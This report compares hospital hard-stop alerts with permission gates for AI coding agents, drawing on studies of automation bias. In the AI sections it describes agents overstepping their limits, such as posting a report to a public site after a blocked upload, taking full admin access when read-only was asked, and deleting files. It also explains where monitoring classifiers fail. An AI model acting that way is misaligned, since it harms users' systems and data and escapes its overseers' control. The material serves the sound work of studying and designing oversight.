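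Requiring approval for exceptions can reduce testing even if the reviewer never refuses a request. Shallal and colleagues mention an earlier scheme at three hospitals, in which clinicians who ordered the test despite a warning had to get approval from the laboratory. The laboratory approved every request, so any reduction in testing must have come from clinicians who cancelled after the warning or decided the test wasn't worth a call.

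### Why these blocks were safer

The warfarin block differs from the blocks on laboratory tests mainly in what happened to patients when the block was wrong. Dose limits on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, offer another comparison. AHRQ summarises a study of these pumps in newborn intensive care that found 160 attempts to exceed the programmed dose limit, some for 5 to 24 times the maximum dose of drugs such as morphine and insulin.

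| Blocked order | What a wrongful block costs | How often the rule is wrong | Route to an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin with the antibiotic | Up to several days without a needed drug | Some patients need both drugs | Call the pharmacist, or enter the one accepted reason |
| Duplicate laboratory test | Usually a phone call | Seldom, if the first result is still useful | Call the laboratory |
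| *C. difficile* test | A later diagnosis | Some patients on laxatives are infected | Ask an infection specialist |
| Infusion far above the maximum dose | Usually the time to re-enter the dose | Very seldom | Correct the dose |

The harm from a delay depends on the patient as well as the order, so a block that does little harm on average can still do serious harm to the patients who most need an exception. Waiting a day for a repeat blood test is harmless for most people, but it could be dangerous for someone whose condition is changing by the hour. Many of the override requests at the Michigan hospitals were for critically ill patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for patients with liver disease who could not stop taking their laxatives.

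Blocking suits rules where the recorded data are nearly enough to show whether an order is a mistake. The software could detect with certainty that a patient had orders for both warfarin and the antibiotic, but not whether the patient had a good reason to take both, so the rule could be a poor guide to what the patient needed. A morphine dose of 24 times the maximum for a newborn, however, is almost certainly a mistake, and further facts about the patient are unlikely to change that.

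Alerts must also use the right data. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in 2025, gives examples of alerts that appeared in the wrong circumstances. One was meant to ensure that staff had checked which medicines a newly admitted patient took at home, but it also appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another used old diagnoses in the patient's record, instead of the reason for admission, to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. Such alerts waste time even when staff can dismiss them, and as hard stops they would hold up staff who had done nothing wrong.

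Blocking only extreme doses and using a soft stop for merely unusual ones can also help. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (2017), a children's intensive care unit that introduced tiered dose alerts had more alerts but fewer overrides. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed.

Exceptions to a blocking alert have to be quick enough for the sickest patient and rare enough for the reviewers to handle. In 2025, *A maximum surgical blood ordering schedule* described a soft stop on blood tests before operations that seldom require a transfusion. The soft stop produced 6,240 alerts in its first three months. Clinicians cancelled the order after 11% of those alerts, and after 6–7% in later quarters. These low rates make the alert look ineffective, which might tempt a hospital to turn it into a hard stop.

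But clinicians had an acceptable reason for continuing with the order in 37% of cases, such as anaemia or a risk that the patient would need a transfusion. With a hard stop, about 25 legitimate orders a day would have needed an exception, compared with about 12 a month for the *C. difficile* tests. A specialist could not carefully review 25 cases a day, and some operations might have started late. The hospital would do better to build the common exceptions into the rule first and then see how many alerts remain.

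### Workarounds

In the review by Powers and colleagues, 10 studies reported how users felt about hard stops, and 3 of them found poor acceptance and workarounds. A workaround is a way to finish the task without satisfying the check, such as using a different form or entering false information.

One hospital required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy, such as whether it was meant to cure the patient, before they could complete a note template. This hard stop did not increase how often clinicians recorded the purpose. Some said they avoided the template because of the block, so the hospital may also have lost other information the template would have recorded.

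In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering incorrect values to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. A third study looked at a compulsory pain assessment, which doctors thought created work without improving their decisions. Many took the fastest route through the form, even when this made the record inaccurate or contradictory.

False entries like these can be worse than an override. The log records an override, so other staff can ask why it happened, but a false value makes the case look normal. The next doctor may rely on that value to choose a treatment, and other automated checks may use it too. The hard stop will also appear to be working in the hospital's figures, because fewer people trigger it.

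In the antibiotic trial, clinicians could clear the alert without speaking to anyone by entering that the drug was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, even if this was untrue. They used this exception only seven times in six months, so false entries can't have been common there. One possible reason is that the exception applied only to the antibiotic, while most of the repeated orders were for warfarin.

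After a hard stop goes live, hospitals can look for signs of workarounds in their data. If many recorded values fall just below the threshold, staff may be adjusting them. A sudden rise in phone orders, or a drop in the use of a particular form, suggests that staff are placing orders another way. Some clinicians may have changed their decisions for good reasons, so these patterns don't prove misuse, but they are easy to check against a sample of patient records.

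Workarounds are not inevitable. TechTarget quotes the Yale review as attributing higher acceptance in some studies to involving users in the design, revising the alert several times and responding quickly to complaints. Two other studies reported that users accepted the hard stops well, and one gave as the probable reason that clinicians seldom encountered them.

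## Human approval and automatic gates for AI agents

A hospital's hard stops cover a few chosen orders. Coding agents started with a much broader stop. By default, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users got so many requests that many stopped reading them. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review now answer most of these requests for the user. Anthropic also tested whether its gate or people stopped more of the dangerous commands.

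### Approval fatigue

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from agents. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% look more closely when the stakes are higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

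Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

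Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to skip close review. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without it, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the true rates may be quite different.

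Some prompts are also hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts users' review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything.

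#### Over-broad permissions

Many users avoid the prompts by writing rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js script, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions.

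Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no approval prompts.

A gate catches none of the harmful commands that a broad rule covers, including some of the most dangerous. For many developers, the realistic alternative to an automatic gate is therefore no check at all, so careful human approval is the wrong baseline for judging one.

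### How auto mode decides

Auto mode's classifier doesn't check most file reads or edits inside the project, though it does check edits to certain protected files. Users can also write rules that let commands skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends any rule that would let nearly all commands skip the classifier, such as one that allows every Python script, and restores it when the user leaves the mode.

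The classifier's quick first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reviews the actions that the first flagged, using the same input, and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. It adds little computation because it seldom runs and can reuse most of the first stage's processing.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from ordinary use) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
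|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear actions but can't flag new ones, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. It cleared about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the first stage had flagged. It also cleared about 5 of the 52 overreaching actions, in addition to any the first stage had missed.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 of every 10,000 checked actions are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the second stage prevents about 809 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, the trade is worthwhile unless a dangerous action takes more than about 130 hours to repair. But an agent can often recover from a wrongful block by itself. If that takes one minute, the limit falls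 to about 13 hours, and repairing a single lost database could easily take longer.

At the same base rate, only about 17% of the actions that auto mode finally blocks would be dangerous. That rate is acceptable for a gate if each mistaken block only makes the agent try once more.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which about 9 were missed, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

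#### Why the classifier misses dangerous actions

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous part of the action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

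What the classifier reads also affects its accuracy. Claude Code withholds the agent's own messages from it. Claude Code also withholds the results of the agent's commands, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the verdict. When Anthropic let the classifier read both, it did worse on overreaching actions. When Anthropic withheld both and the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

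Without the results, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Claude Code now checks the project for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the answer to the classifier.

Users can also tighten the gate during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the classifier rereads the conversation for this limit at each check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A written rule against the command stays in effect when this happens.

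Results on ordinary work don't carry over to unclear instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions on deliberately ambiguous requests, a much harder workload than Anthropic's.

### Refusal, retry and escalation

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction not to try to get around the block. In one example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. In another case, the user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

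The reason given for a block has to be specific enough to help. The warfarin alert gave no guidance for some patients who needed both drugs, and a vague refusal could leave an agent stuck in the same way. In most sessions, Claude Code now shows only the rule that the action broke, such as the one against sending data outside, without a written explanation. This may be enough for the agent to find another approach, but it gives a user less help in deciding whether the block was a mistake.

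After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to ordinary approval prompts until the user approves an action.

Random false alarms would seldom trigger either limit. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, each independently, the chance that it wrongly blocks three particular actions in a row is about 1 in 16 million. Twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions on average. With the first stage alone, they would take only about 235, and users would soon have to approve commands by hand again.

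Three blocks in a row usually have a common cause. The agent may keep attempting something it shouldn't do, or the classifier may lack a fact about the user's systems, such as which storage belongs to the company. Anthropic says the usual cause is missing information of this kind. A person can often supply it immediately, which is a much better use of their time than approving routine commands.

An unattended agent has nobody to ask for approval. Claude Code used to end the process in this case, but it now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue, so that a few false alarms don't make a long job fail. But Anthropic introduced the limits to protect against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and they no longer stop such an agent in an unattended run.

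### Auto-review in Codex

With Auto-review, a second agent approves or refuses Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustrative count of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests, and 3 of those 7 reached the user.

The two companies' gates differ in several ways:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | Most reads, most edits inside the project, and commands that narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
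| What the reviewing model reads | The user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's written instructions | The user's messages, the agent's commands, their results and the agent's visible messages |
| Repeated refusals that interrupt the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| Overreaching actions missed in the company's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

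The miss rates in the last row don't show which gate is better, because the companies tested them on different cases. OpenAI used synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its traffic.

The second agent can also look things up before it decides, but it rarely does. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues assign the review to a separate agent because having to complete the user's task pressures the main agent to treat an approval as just another obstacle. OpenAI says that after a refusal, Codex must not seek the same result indirectly. It has to find a substantially safer approach or ask the user.

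The low number of refusals makes Auto-review unobtrusive, but it doesn't show that the refusals were correct. In a separate test on requests that users had approved, the second agent refused 0.9%. If users would have approved all 720 requests in the count, that rate would produce six or seven refusals, almost exactly the number observed. So users might have allowed most of the requests that were refused. But users also approve dangerous requests, so some of those refusals may have been right.

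OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox if too many harmless actions need review. For example, a user can let Codex write to a specific scratch folder, or allow only the command that runs the project's tests. This reduces the number of checks without making the reviewing agent more lenient. A rule allowing every "python" command, however, removes most of the boundary that agent guards.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

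Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

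The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which we can work out the rest of this table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. That is 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone, and it would have required a prompt for every command.

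People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. This fits the complaints about approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late prompts may have gone disproportionately to people who were careless from the start.

Anthropic supports the experiment with figures from real use. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting a task, which suggests that they read plans more critically.

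The other figures come from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 on the 10-point severity scale. Unrequested harm of at least that severity occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

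### How far the evidence goes

The experiment is the strongest of these three pieces of evidence because people and auto mode judged the same commands. With more than 1,000 testers, chance can't explain the gap. The main doubt is whether developers at work behave like the testers. Testers have no code of their own to lose and may want to finish quickly, while developers know which database is live and will have to answer for deleting it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

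To match auto mode, working developers would have to stop about six and a half times the share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped. Auto mode therefore seems very likely to be better than approving commands out of habit. Anthropic hasn't shown that it is better than careful review, and the experiment didn't test that.

The published results are also limited to dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless ones. Clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to catch than the overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test, which looked like reasonable steps in the user's task.

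Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety results. An outside vendor collected the answers in the experiment, but Anthropic commissioned the experiment and sells the product that did well in it.

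#### Approval rates

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI's second agent approves about 99%, and nobody treats that as evidence of carelessness.

The comparison with plans is weak for the same reason. A user may reject a plan because it would take too long, uses the wrong library or misses part of the task. Such revisions are an ordinary part of planning and seldom concern danger. Users have fewer reasons like these to reject a single command.

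Blocks are just as hard to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a refusal by auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a refusal even if every action were harmless. Gusto would have to judge a sample of the refused actions to find out how many were dangerous.

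#### Flagged sessions

The figures from flagged sessions come from real work, but the auto-mode and manual-approval sessions may differ in ways unrelated to the gate. At the time, auto mode was off unless users turned it on, and Anthropic had advised them since March not to rely on it in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice did their most dangerous work with manual approval, so serious harm would be more common in those sessions even if both methods were equally good at preventing it.

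The way Anthropic selected the sessions could also distort the result. Suppose there are 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, and six of each include serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. These are the rates Anthropic reports, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. To rule this out, we would need to know the total number of sessions in each mode and how many were flagged.

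#### A test with plainer prompts

People did much better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

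In Yan's study, one group approved or refused every action and stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But Yan's prompts were easier to understand, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned a real problem. Any of these differences could explain the better result, so 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on what people can do.

A second group saw only the ten actions that a monitoring model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The model therefore had a recall of 100% and a precision of 70%. The group still approved 46% of the overreaching actions it saw and refused about 11% of the legitimate ones. With a person making the final decision, the monitor stopped only 54% of the overreach, although it had flagged all of it.

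Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy to have it done. In the group that saw every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, that group stopped 68% of the overreach.

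A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group stopped only 40% of the overreach. Letting users set their own rules doesn't reduce approval fatigue if they mostly choose "ask".

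### Commands that hide their effects

A person and a classifier can both misjudge a command because its text doesn't show everything it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which usually deletes temporary files left over from building a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could include the source code and its entire history.

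Under auto mode's instructions, the classifier should judge a script by its contents if the agent wrote it during the session. But the contents of a script that was already in the project may not appear in anything the classifier reads. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the classifier would then also block the command when the script is harmless.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a gate called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access, then runs the command in the environment. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether it tried to connect to anything. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent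 why it rejected the command.

A test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode's classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Caper also blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, while the classifier blocked 3.9%.

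On a broader set of 682 tasks, agents caused harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper, which shows how much a gate can gain from better information. An agent with no approval system caused harm in 19.7% of these tasks, but it ran in a different program, so the difference between 19.7% and 14.8% may not be entirely due to auto mode. The classifier in these tests was also an OpenAI model running inside Claude Code, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic supplies it.

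Caper's decisions took about three seconds, no longer than the same model took without the report of effects. But the method works only for effects that Caper can reverse, such as a deletion inside its saved environment, and not for an email or a payment. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. For commands that act on outside services, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, a trial run would need a realistic copy of the service.

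### Where the companies still recommend human review

Both companies say their gates reduce risk but do not guarantee safety. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is substantially safer for people who had turned off approval prompts, but arguably less safe for those who had carefully reviewed every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it should be used with good sandbox design and other monitoring, such as the after-the-fact reviews described earlier. Such gates are not designed to stop a model that hides its intent.

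Some users restrict auto mode in similar ways. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live cloud systems and checks each action manually. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, also leaves it when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work, so he can read each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In all three cases, a mistake would affect people or systems outside the developer's own project, where version control can't undo it.

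This advice makes sense only if the person reviews more carefully in those cases. They may well do so, since they have chosen to review a few important actions and know the stakes. None of the studies above tests this directly. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in the session, but they had no reason to expect any.

A user in auto mode can also write a rule that requires Claude Code to always ask for approval before running certain commands, such as those that push code to a shared repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies such rules before the classifier, and the first step that matches an action decides it. The approval prompt therefore appears to replace the classifier's check instead of adding to it. If the user approves the command out of habit, it gets less scrutiny than an ordinary command that goes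 to the classifier.

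## When people trust the monitor too much

Developers who approve prompts without reading them and clinicians who dismiss correct alerts give the monitor too little weight. People can also give it too much, in three ways:

- They follow a wrong alert. For example, a doctor cancels a drug that the patient needs because the software flagged it. Researchers call this an error of commission.
- They miss a problem because no alert came. A developer looks over a code change with a bug in it, sees that the automated reviewer had no comments, and approves the change. This is an error of omission.
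- They check less because they believe a gate catches everything. This complacency lets through even problems that the gate was never built to find.

The next table rates how much each design exposes people to these failures. The ratings are inferences from how the designs work, not measurements.

| Design | Following a wrong alert | Missing a problem because no alert came | Checking less because of a gate |
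|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | None | None | None, if users know that nobody acts on the verdicts |
| Passive note or soft stop | High | High | Moderate, because the decision is still the user's |
| Approval prompt without a verdict | Low | Moderate, if users assume that anything risky would bring up a prompt | Moderate |
| Hard stop with third-party override | High for the person who reviews exceptions | High | High |
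| Block with no override | None, although wrongful blocks still happen | High | High |

### Why fewer alerts can increase complacency

Raising a monitor's precision reduces alert fatigue because people see fewer false alarms. But as they see it make fewer mistakes, the absence of an alert starts to look like proof that nothing is wrong.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Suppose a developer who still reads the agent's work would stop half of those in time. Then 5 or 6 out of every 100 dangerous commands would do damage, compared with 11 if the developer stopped reading.

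Even so, the developer is better off with the gate, unless they used to stop more than 89% of dangerous commands without it. The testers in the experiment stopped 13.6%. Complacency is much more harmful when the gate is weak. If a gate catches 40% of dangerous commands and the developer used to catch 60%, relying entirely on the gate raises the number that get through from 40 to 60 in every 100. Users can't easily tell whether a gate has left them better or worse off, because no message appears when it misses a command.

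So far, people don't seem to trust OpenAI's code reviewer too much. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee, and they report that fewer approved changes now need a later bug fix. This is encouraging, but the result includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

### Complacency and attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. It is often a reasonable way to divide effort, since a task that has run smoothly for an hour seems to need less watching than one that needs constant steering, but it becomes a problem when the automation fails.

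In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), students steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, students noticed about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about 82%. Students whose only task was to watch the gauges noticed nearly all of the failures. A developer who oversees a gate of constant reliability while busy with other work faces both of the conditions in which the students did worst.

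Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured errors of omission and commission in another flight simulation. Students with a computer aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded to 97% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it.

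#### Rare problems

Even without automation, people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, because they give up the search sooner when they seldom find anything. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

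Professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted test mammograms into radiologists' normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

A good gate makes problems rarer for whoever checks after it. In the example from the threshold section, 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the monitor flags 9 of them. If the pipeline blocks everything flagged, one dangerous action remains among about 9,900. A person who reads all of these will probably see only harmless actions for weeks, and the experiments suggest that this makes them more likely to miss the dangerous one. Having someone review everything a good gate passes is therefore a poor use of their time.

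### What happens when the advice is wrong

Most recent experiments test AI assistants that suggest an answer, not monitors that only raise alarms. A wrong suggestion can act like a false alarm if it leads someone to abandon a correct answer, or like a missing alarm if it confirms a mistake they had made.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

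Physicians who got the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, and the recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, scores in the cases with errors must have been about 28 points lower.

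The trial compared physicians who received wrong AI advice with physicians who received correct AI advice, so it doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. Some of the gap between the groups must come from the help that the first group missed. An experiment needs a group without AI to separate this effect from the harm of being misled.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, the doctors could see diagnoses suggested by an AI assistant that listened to the conversation. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% when the assistant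 ran unseen. So about two-thirds of the matching errors that look like deference might have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both the doctors and the AI. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance.

The assistant still helped overall. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although consultations with it took 10.7% longer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. A monitor can improve the average result while making some errors more likely, so the average alone is a poor test for over-reliance.

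#### People checking AI systems

The same pattern appears when people judge the output of AI systems. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was true. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from an AI model with a short reason for each, or worked through smaller questions that a model had mostly answered in advance. The researchers took the most common answer of three raters.

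| | Raters alone | With three possible answers | With pre-answered smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on questions the model got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the assisted raters did better on questions that the model got right. The second row matters more for oversight, because people check a model's verdict to catch its mistakes, and with assistance they caught roughly 40% fewer. When detailed plans were unsafe, unassisted raters recognised the danger 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the assisted groups. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the results.

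### Experience, training and a second person

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

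| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

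Experience helps only if people learn from the system's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into those who would respond well to a drug and those who would not. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though they saw the result of each treatment.

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

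*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) tested whether training or a second person would reduce errors made with a computer aid. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events it failed to announce. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check, while a missing alert doesn't. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

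A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same advice before they decide. Shi and colleagues combined three raters' answers, but this did not prevent the drop on questions the model got wrong. A second reviewer is more likely to catch an error if they haven't seen the monitor's verdict or the first reviewer's decision.

### Loss of skill

Relying on a monitor can also affect how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. It compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

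Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

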